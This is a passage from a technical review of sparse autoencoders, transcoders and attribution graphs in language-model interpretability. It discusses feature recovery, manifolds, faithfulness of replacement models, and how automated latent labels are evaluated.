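However, the decomposition explains only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and its 2,304 directions are too few to include one for every specific concept. The unexplained part of the Einstein atom could contain a direction specific to Einstein. In that case, the atom would mix a specific feature with several general ones, much like the merged "short" atom, and the model could still have atomic features that this SAE failed to separate.

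Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop this possibility into a theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that premises 1 and 2 hold exactly for a true dictionary, with at most K features present and none in a negative amount. They prove that if the data contain a rich enough variety of every combination of K features, any other dictionary in which sparse codes remain distinguishable needs at least K active atoms to describe every activation exactly. If that other dictionary has fewer atoms than the true one, it needs at least 2K active atoms.

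Real SAEs are probably much too small to describe every activation exactly, so a second theorem covers dictionaries with only m atoms. It states that such a dictionary, trained with the right sparsity and close enough to the lowest possible error, approximately recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain the feature, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features after the m most common. Small dictionaries should therefore find the most common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones.

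The theorem covers only on the order of √m features, where m is the number of dictionary atoms, if the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i². For 131,072 atoms, that is about 360 features if the constant is one. If the frequency is proportional to 1/i, the theorem covers almost no features unless the dictionary is nearly complete. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

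Tests of the theory used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search and comparison. The SAEs were trained on 90 million texts and had 512 to 131,072 latents, with 32 allowed to be active in the smallest and 128 in the largest. About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, meaning an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. Principal components overlapped by at most 15%.

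The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues found this for texts that begin with "a". The table shows how often the best latent for this property was active on texts with three specific beginnings:

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
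| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

They compare latents to molecules made of atomic features. With room for only one latent, the SAE learns a mixture that is active for the whole family. With a few more, it learns one latent for each specific beginning, each including part of the direction for "a". With enough latents, it can represent the general and specific features separately.

The dip disappeared when the team let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. Having too few active latents may therefore cause more splitting than having too few atoms. In the "short" example, merging p and c no longer improves the reconstruction if the SAE can use two latents for the word. With an L1 penalty, however, merging still lowers the loss even when more latents could be active.

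### Whether the two findings conflict

Both teams found that larger dictionaries add features that smaller ones lack and keep close copies of many existing latents. They disagree about which dictionary to treat as more basic. Leask and colleagues break the atoms of a large dictionary down into directions like those of a small one, while Peng and colleagues break the atoms of small dictionaries down into those of their largest one. Succeeding at either decomposition doesn't establish that the resulting parts are the model's own units.

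The difference in sparsity could explain part of the disagreement. The GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 between 35 and 44 at every size, whereas Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents as their dictionaries grew. If their theory is right, larger GPT-2 dictionaries with a higher L0 should have separate latents for "scientist" and "Einstein", and the Einstein atom should no longer contain the general direction. The same meta-SAE method could test this.

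Other results make it doubtful that a higher L0 is enough. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between runs when more latents were active and when the dictionary was larger. The comparison isn't direct, because Paulo and Belrose looked for matches in an SAE of equal size, while Peng and colleagues mostly searched dictionaries much larger than the original. The 26% to 59% overlap between SAEs of equal size trained on different texts is much closer to Paulo and Belrose's figures than the 70% is.

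Embedding models may also be an easier case. The vector for a whole text mostly has to capture what the text is about, while an activation in the middle of a language model also contains intermediate results that later layers will use. Peng and colleagues say the residual stream is a natural next test.

Even a latent that reappears in every dictionary may reflect the training texts rather than the model's computation. Results on models with random weights reinforce this concern. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents for the Gemini model had a counterpart in the Nemotron dictionary with a correlation of at least 0.7. These could be features that both models learned, but the matches could also arise because both SAEs were trained on the same texts. There is fairly good evidence for common, stable directions, at least in embedding models, but much less evidence that a complete list of a model's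 units exists and that large enough SAEs will find it.

### Features with more than one dimension

Premise 1 fails if a feature needs several directions at once. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and others showed that language models can represent the days of the week around a circle. Leask and colleagues describe one of that paper's examples, in which a group of GPT-2 latents together reconstruct the weekdays as a cycle. Two coordinates can describe a position on a circle, but they are not separate features because each limits the other. On a unit circle, for instance, if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0.

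*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports curved arrangements of activations, or manifolds, for ages, temperatures, days and colours in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether the model uses them, the team gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The model's outputs changed smoothly along the way, so the positions affect its behaviour, but this test alone doesn't show that the model uses the whole curve as one unit.

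An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. In capture, a small group of atoms spans the space that contains the manifold, and the SAE uses the same group for every point on it. In tiling, each atom covers only part of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues found that, in artificial data made from known manifolds, capture worked best with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE used atoms from unrelated groups, and with more, it spread each manifold over many redundant atoms, an effect the researchers call dilution. In real models, they mostly found a fragmented mixture of capture and tiling.

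The triangle of directions from the first section shows how this can make training runs disagree. Non-negative combinations of three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on a circle, using at most two atoms at a time. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all three atoms by 60 degrees gives a dictionary with the same error and the same average L0 and L1. But each rotated atom has a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with any original atom, so Paulo and Belrose's method would count all three latents as unshared.

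Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this accounts for some of the disagreement between runs, though how much is unclear. It seems a poor explanation for latents with narrow meanings, such as the one for court citations. They also note that steering with a single latent may push an activation off the curve, which could explain why such steering is often unreliable.

One proposed method looks for groups of latents after training by fitting a statistical model to which latents tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. It uses these patterns rather than the latents' directions because neighbouring tiles on a curve may have quite different directions. On artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds. The method is less reliable when latents belong partly to several manifolds, as some did in practice.

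Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary atomic features can also produce curves if their amounts vary together. In their dictionaries, small sets of latents reproduced the curved arrangements of dates and colours. The two accounts may describe the same vectors equally well. If so, they can't be distinguished by reconstruction or by the shape of the data, and one would need to test whether later layers use the separate amounts or the position on the curve.

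### How sparse features are, and whether tokens are independent

Premise 2 is hard to test because researchers choose an SAE's L0, so an L0 of 40 doesn't show that about 40 features are present. Peng and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had too few active latents, which would explain the clusters of similar atoms in them, such as those for places in San Francisco. In Peng and colleagues' own SAEs, the median cosine similarity between latents for different two-letter beginnings fell from 0.144 to 0.008 when the total number of latents rose from 32,768 to 131,072 and the number of active latents doubled.

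Many more features could be active at once than current SAEs assume and still be recoverable in principle. If the constant in the first section's formula for nonlinear recovery is set to one, 4,096 dimensions are enough to recover about 545 active features out of a million. If that many were active, an SAE limited to 40 active latents would have to merge or omit most of them.

The usual objective also treats tokens as independent of one another. It adds up a separate loss for each token, so shuffling all the activations in a document would leave the total unchanged. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) reports a result from Lubana and others that minimising this loss amounts to finding the most probable codes if each token's code is independent of the others. That assumption describes text poorly, because a topic or a speaker's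 tone can last for many sentences.

Temporal SAEs drop this assumption. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two approaches, one that encourages codes to change smoothly over the sequence and one that separates what the context predicts from what is new. Both could help with features that persist, such as a topic, because ordinary SAE training does not encourage the same latent to stay active from one word to the next.

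Mencattini and colleagues applied a similar idea to images, where neighbouring patches often show the same object. Their Spatial-SAE splits each code into two parts. Training encourages neighbouring patches to share the first part, while the second is for local details. The method recovered known features better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 artificial settings, although the data had the same two-part structure as the method. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, its latents matched labelled concepts better and covered whole regions more consistently, but it reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

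## Dictionaries for computations and for several layers

Unlike an image patch, an activation is an intermediate result that later layers use. A good decomposition should therefore preserve the activation's effect on those layers, which the usual SAE objective does not measure. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the next layer uses only the second number. The reconstruction (10, 0) has a squared error of 1 and (8, 1) has a squared error of 4, so the SAE's loss favours (10, 0), even though it erases everything the next layer would have used.

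### Where to take the activations

The residual stream accumulates the contributions of all earlier blocks, so a dictionary trained on it is well suited to studying what the model represents at a given depth. To study what a single attention or MLP block does, researchers can instead train a dictionary on that block's output.

To cover a whole model, researchers often train a separate dictionary for every layer. This is wasteful in the residual stream, because most of its contents pass unchanged from one layer to the next. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) cites evidence that SAEs on neighbouring residual stream layers learn very similar latents, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones.

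Separate dictionaries can also miss a feature that several layers build together. Suppose five MLPs each add 0.2 of a feature, and the loss includes a penalty of 0.1 for every active latent. A latent for one MLP's share removes a squared error of only 0.04, so using it would increase the loss. A single latent that covered all five shares would remove a total squared error of 0.2 for the same penalty, so using it would reduce the loss.

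### Other inputs and targets

Several extensions of the SAE change what the dictionary reads or what it has to predict. Each keeps a sparse code, through a penalty or a fixed number of active latents, and the rest of the loss is as follows:

| Method | Input | Target | Error that training minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | One activation | The same activation | Squared error |
| End-to-end SAE | One activation | The model's output probabilities | KL divergence |
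| Transcoder | An MLP's input | The same MLP's output | Squared error |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers | The same activations | Squared error, summed over layers |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | Every MLP's output | Squared error, summed over layers |

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* addresses the problem in the opening example with an end-to-end SAE. During training, the language model runs with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation. The loss compares the resulting output probabilities q with the original probabilities p using the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when the two are equal. Reconstruction errors that do not affect the output therefore do not increase this loss. But this loss alone does not require the reconstruction to resemble the original activation,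 so later layers may produce the same output through different computations.

A crosscoder gives each latent a separate atom in each layer. It sums encoder readings from all the layers into a single code z, and reconstructs the activation at layer l as Dₗz plus an offset. A feature that persists through ten layers then needs one latent instead of ten.

The same design can compare two models, such as a language model before and after fine-tuning, with the models in place of the layers. If a latent's atom is long in one model and has almost zero length in the other, only one model seems to represent that feature. An L1 penalty can create this appearance even when both models represent the feature. With λ = 0.2, the shrinkage derived earlier subtracts 0.1 from each amount, so a feature present in amounts of 1 in one model and 0.08 in the other would get amounts of 0.9 and 0.

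### Tracing an effect through an MLP

A transcoder imitates an MLP with a wider, sparser one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it for an MLP input x as

z = ReLU(Wx + b), with output Dz + b′

and train it to minimise

‖MLP(x) − (Dz + b′)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Its main attraction is that it makes connections between latents easy to calculate. Take latent i in one layer's transcoder and latent j in a later layer's. When latent i has the coefficient cᵢ, it adds cᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and latent j reads the stream with its encoder row wⱼ. Leaving aside the rescaling step and any path through attention, the direct contribution of i to the value entering j's ReLU is

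cᵢ (dᵢ · wⱼ)

If the coefficient is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, latent i contributes 2. The coefficient depends on the text, but the dot product comes from the weights alone and is the same for every text.

No such number exists for an SAE on the MLP's output, because the original neurons lie between its latents and anything earlier. Suppose an earlier latent adds an amount a to the input of a neuron that computes ReLU(a + r), where r comes from everything else in the activation. Raising a from 0 to 2 increases the neuron's output by 2 if r is 1, but has no effect if r is −3. A typical SAE latent depends on many neurons, each with its own r.

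Researchers can still trace SAE latents on a particular input by editing them or using gradients. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one such method, sparse feature circuits, which connects SAE latents and reconstruction errors and tests how they affect a task. Such a test might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one sentence, but not whether a latent for English surnames could do the same in another.

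Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what latents in GPT-2 Small respond to without seeing any text that activated them. They traced one latent's inputs back to earlier latents and used the weights to find which tokens those responded to. The tokens included semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, so they guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in citations. The examples that activated it most strongly did include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

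Fixed weights can also mislead. A larger study, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), found that even among the strongest positive connections, a significant share linked latents that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. These connections are probably interference between overlapping directions, and the researchers had to filter them out using data on which latents are active together.

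### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs trained on MLP outputs with transcoders for the same MLPs. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map of the input, W_skip x, to the output, so that the latents need not account for the part of the MLP that is roughly linear. A language model described about 500 latents from each dictionary and then used the descriptions to judge which texts would activate them, where guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also measured how much the original model's prediction loss rose when each dictionary's output replaced the MLP's. All the dictionaries in this table used 32 active latents:

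| Model | Latents | Accuracy, SAE | Accuracy, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

On Pythia-160M, an ordinary transcoder was nearly as easy to describe as the skip version, at 78.7%, but it raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE. The skip version's lower loss therefore comes from its skip connection, a dense map that nobody has yet interpreted. Transcoders showed about as much feature absorption as SAEs, which makes sense because they use the same sparsity constraint.

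Some of the gain in interpretability may come from where the encoder reads activations. A transcoder's encoder reads the MLP's input, while the SAEs in this comparison read its output. Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder with an SAE that also read the MLP's input. In a blind test, 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents were rated interpretable, a difference too small to be good evidence that transcoders are more interpretable.

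In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested an SAE and a transcoder on a language model whose true units are known. They trained the five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, so each MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained the SAE and the transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active, and found the closest atom to each true vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

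The SAE did badly even though these data fit its assumptions exactly and its dictionary had the right size. The transcoder had the advantage of sharing the MLP's form, but it still did better when the researchers changed the number of active latents or the sparsity rule. With an average of 0.709, many of the true vectors were still only roughly recovered, and ordinary language models have no built-in sparse units like these.

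### Latents that write to several layers

A transcoder for each layer still finds repeated features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next. Their cross-layer transcoder reduces such chains by letting each latent contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. The prediction for the third MLP, for example, is

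ŷ₃ = D₁₃z₁ + D₂₃z₂ + D₃₃z₃

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the codes computed from the residual stream at the first three layers, and D₁₃ contains the atoms with which first-layer latents write to the third. All the Copenhagen latents in the chain collapsed into latents in the first layer. The average path from the input to the output on this prompt fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

The extra atoms increase the compute needed for training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. They also found that cross-layer transcoders perform at least as well as per-layer ones for the same training compute, because they need fewer latents. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with researchers from five organisations, reviewed this line of work in August 2025. In the review's tests on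 GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders also did better than per-layer ones, but not dramatically.

### Building an attribution graph

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder gives a replacement model, which computes with latents instead of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for an 18-layer research model. The largest, with 10 million latents, chose the same next token as the original model on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

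To study one prompt more accurately, the team corrects the replacement model and draws its computation as an attribution graph:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws from each earlier one. They then hold these patterns and the rescaling factors fixed.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder. At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, as an error node.
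3. They draw an edge from each token, active latent and error node to every later latent or output that it affects directly. The weight of the edge is the size of that effect.
4. They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

Fixing the attention patterns makes attention a linear operation, so the edges into a latent add up to the value that enters its activation function. The error nodes make the corrected model's output identical to the original's on that prompt by construction, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace a path back through them.

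The same procedure works with other units. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the original MLP neurons.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million latents across all layers. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

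The researchers grouped latents with similar meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, the Dallas group activates a Texas group, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. Both paths lead to latents that promote "Austin". Another path goes from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

They then tested the graph on the original model by setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made the model output something other than a capital.

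In a more specific test, they took the California latents from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed Texas and activated California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state. The test doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes from the two-step path and how much from the shortcut, particularly since the edits were stronger than switching latents off.

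### How much of the computation the graphs cover

The Dallas example was selected from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The replacement score measures the fraction of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens. Suppose 80% of the influence on the output comes from latents and 20% from error nodes, and the latents get 75% of their input from tokens and 25% from error nodes. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, and the other 40% starts at error nodes. Completeness is more lenient and gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly explained.

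For one example graph from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness of 0.80, so errors accounted for 39% of the influence. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B at low sparsity levels. Both models are much smaller than Haiku, and errors still accounted for about a fifth of the influence.

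Errors can hide how a model processes prompts that matter for safety. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why latents related to refusal had become active.

Fixing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to information copied from option B, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The OpenMOSS group has since added sparse units for attention, and the interpretability website Neuronpedia can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt.

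### Matching the output by a different mechanism

A replacement model could produce the same outputs as the original through a different mechanism, and the graph would then describe the replacement's mechanism rather than the original's. Researchers call agreement between the two mechanisms mechanistic faithfulness. Korznikov and colleagues obtained a close match without it by training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs with 8,192. The error was about 8%, but each neuron in the imitation mixed roughly 150 of the original ones. A sparsity constraint rules out that solution, but not every other unfaithful one.

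Arithmetic may be a case of this in a real model. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review cites evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. But attribution graphs for addition show latents that act like lookup-table entries, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The lookup table may reproduce the answers while splitting the geometry the model uses into separate latents.

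Another weakness of cross-layer transcoders is that skipping layers changes the order of events. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly activating each other. If the original model does this, the cross-layer graph omits it.

Matching the model's output more closely doesn't necessarily improve the replacement score. In one experiment in Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 skip transcoders on both the usual reconstruction error and the KL divergence from the original model's output. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

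For the same reason, high agreement on outputs doesn't show that two models compute them the same way. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for Qwen3-0.6B matched the original's next token on 98.7% of the prompts in its tests. The paper takes this to rule out a poor decomposition as the reason a certain circuit seemed to be missing, but the agreement alone doesn't rule that out.

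Interventions are a better test. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how the later latents changed in the original model. The influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same small changes to the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful. The graphs therefore seem fairly reliable for nearby effects and much less reliable for long chains of effects.

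Some interventions provide little evidence that the graph is correct. Lindsey and colleagues usually hold the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect before that layer automatically agrees with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

Even when an edit changes the output, it may not show how the model normally produces that output. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and others, in which an edit combines two directions. The first varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit carries information from the first direction to the second, which changes the answer by a route the model never uses on its own.

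*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) controls for a simpler problem, which is that almost any large edit might change the answer. It compares each edit with one that uses the same number of randomly chosen latents from the same layers. This can show that the choice of latents matters, but it would not detect a dormant route like the one in Makelov's example.

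## Testing whether a latent means what its label says

An attribution graph is reliable only if the labels on its latents are accurate. The graph for the Dallas prompt, for example, explains the answer "Austin" only if the latents in the Texas group represent Texas. Researchers can test a label by checking when the latent is active, which should be on text that fits the label and not on other text. If the label also describes the latent's effect, strengthening the latent should change the model's output accordingly.

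### How language models write and score labels

Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so researchers have language models do it. In this procedure, called automated interpretability, one model writes a description from passages that activate a latent, and a second model uses the description to predict where the latent is active in unseen text. Bills and others introduced it in 2023 by having GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. Several of the interpretability scores in earlier sections come from this procedure.

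*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the prediction step. Simulation, which Cunningham and colleagues used, takes a lot of compute because the second model must predict an activation for every token. In detection, the second model only picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens activate the latent.

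*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical detection test. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second copy of the model then used the description to classify 50 passages that activated the latent at varying strengths and 50 random inactive ones. The score is the second copy's accuracy, so random guessing gives 0.5.

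### How a good score can hide a poor label

Suppose a latent's label is "bridges", and a sample of 10,000 passages looks like this:

| Passages | Mention a bridge | Don't mention one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest activations | 20 | 0 |
| 80 weaker activations | 40 | 40 |
| 9,900 inactive | 240 | 9,660 |

Precision is the share of passages activating the latent that fit its label. It is 100% for the 20 strongest activations but only 60% for all 100 activations. Recall is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the latent. The latent is active on 60 of the 300 passages that mention a bridge, so its recall is 20%.

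False positives would barely lower the label's score on a detection test with random inactive passages, because only 2.4% of inactive passages mention a bridge. Suppose the second model predicts "active" exactly when a passage mentions a bridge. With 50 typical active passages and 50 random inactive ones, it gets 30 of the active passages and about 49 of the inactive ones right, for an accuracy of 79%. If the active passages all come from the top 20, accuracy rises to 99%. If every inactive passage mentioned a bridge, accuracy with the typical active passages would be 30%.

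Feature absorption could easily produce a latent like this, if narrower latents for particular bridges took over most of the cases.

### Specificity in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity". To measure specificity, they asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a latent's label fits the text on which the latent is active:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
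| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | The label relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating text |
| 2 | The label relates loosely to the activating text, or relates to text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the activating text |

Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations of each of four latents matched the latent's label. The labels were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong activations were rated highly consistent with the labels, but scores fell as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, is weakly active on similar bridges and other landmarks. Weaker activations may reflect lower confidence in Sonnet or less central examples of a concept. The SAE may also have separated features imperfectly, or the labels may be slightly wrong. The team chose these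 four latents because they are easy to interpret, so the ratings are not representative of latents in general.

Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. As a basic check, the team used the first sentence of Wikipedia's Golden Gate Bridge article in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent on each version of the sentence.

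For a more representative test, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons. Opus wrote descriptions of both, and its predictions of their activations on unseen text were significantly better for latents. It also rated random latents as significantly more specific than neurons in the preceding layer. For 82% of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, so most latents were not just copies of neurons. But a comparison with neurons doesn't show how well an SAE would score if the language model, or the SAE itself, had learned very little.

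### What triggers a latent and what it does

A label can be right about what activates a latent but wrong about how the latent affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. From these two facts, one can guess that the feature helps the model produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

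They wrote descriptions from three kinds of evidence. The usual kind is the passages that activate a latent most strongly. Another is vocabulary projection, which takes the latent's atom, applies the model's final rescaling step, and computes its dot product with each token's output weights. The highest values show which tokens the latent promotes. For the third, they raised the latent's coefficient on 32 random passages and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

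Each description then went through two tests. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five, a fairly lenient standard. For the output test, the team generated a set of texts while amplifying the latent, then did the same for two random latents. A judge model had to pick the set that matched the description, and random guessing would be right one time in three.

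For SAE latents and neurons from Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-2, descriptions based on activating passages usually did better on the input test, while descriptions based on outputs usually did better on the output test. The gaps were as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests, but even then the judge matched only about 66% of the residual stream descriptions and 45% to 50% of the MLP descriptions.

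The team also compared descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma-2 latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the input and output descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

For most of these latents, a label based on the text that activates them only partly describes their effect on the output. Anyone who plans to edit a latent needs to test that effect separately.

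Output descriptions can also help find text that activates a supposedly dead latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for Gemma-2-2B latents with no known activating text, and activated 62% of the residual stream latents and 9% of the MLP latents. But most of these latents responded to a prompt containing only a start-of-text marker and one other token. Such an unusual input might activate a latent for reasons unrelated to its description.

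### Labels for models that have learned nothing

In a paper previously titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues tested whether labels score well because of what a language model has learned. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and then on three random versions of the same models. The first version had the weights from before training. The second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix. The third was like the second but kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained models with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurred.

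For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents and then took the fuzzing test. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained version, but this gap narrowed as models grew.

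A simple argument shows how this could happen. Suppose the vectors that enter the network are already sparse sums, x = Dz. Multiplying them by a random matrix R gives

Rx = (RD)z

which has the same code z with a different dictionary, RD. An SAE could therefore find much the same latents after the multiplication as before it. A real transformer also has nonlinear steps, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks seemed to preserve sparse structure or even increase it. They leave open which effect explains the results on Pythia.

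But the latents from random models were simpler. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, a latent at layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity by the entropy of each latent's activations over tokens, which is low if the latent responds to only one or a few tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. In the largest model, only the trained version had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

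Heap and colleagues show that a high average score is not evidence of learning, since an accurate label may describe structure that was already in the text. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features. Bricken and colleagues did find a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer transformer, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where concepts are often rare and their rarity reflects their meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

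The scores are also insensitive to the SAE's quality. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard one, but its labels scored about as well.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, the atoms stayed at their random starting directions. In another, each atom could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In a third, the encoder directions stayed random. The rest of each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens.

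The researchers tested two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The classification test uses the single most informative latent, and the editing test measures whether changing latents can change one fact about a subject without changing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
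|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

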